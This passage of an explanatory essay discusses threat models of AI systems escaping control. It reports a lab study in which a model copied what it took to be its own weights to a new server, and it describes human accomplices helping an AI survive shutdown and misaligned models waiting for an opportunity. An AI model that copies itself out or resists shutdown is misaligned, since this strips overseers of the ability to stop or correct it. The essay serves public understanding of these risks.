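The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that agents could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause loss of control. Models also could not reliably complete some steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. In one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. METR similarly found that rogue deployments inside AI companies could not yet be made highly robust.

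A human accomplice removes some obstacles to an AI system's survival, because a person can show an identity document, rent a server, pay the bill and restart the agent when it crashes. Tests of what a system can do alone may therefore underestimate how long it could survive with help. But until the system can manage without the accomplice, police may be able to stop it through an ordinary criminal investigation, by arresting that person and seizing the equipment.

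Even if an uncontrolled AI system survives, it may not cause a catastrophe. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares such systems to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The comparison is reassuring about weak systems, but less so about a system that could find new ways into computers as people closed the old ones.

People who give an AI a harmful goal may provide more warning than a misaligned model that is waiting for a good opportunity. Some will be too impatient to wait and will launch agents that have no chance of success, as the developer of ChaosGPT did. Defenders can study those failures and watch for the first agents that are hard to shut down. But the warning could be short if a newly released open model is much better at surviving than the last, because everyone waiting for such a model would get it on the same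 day.
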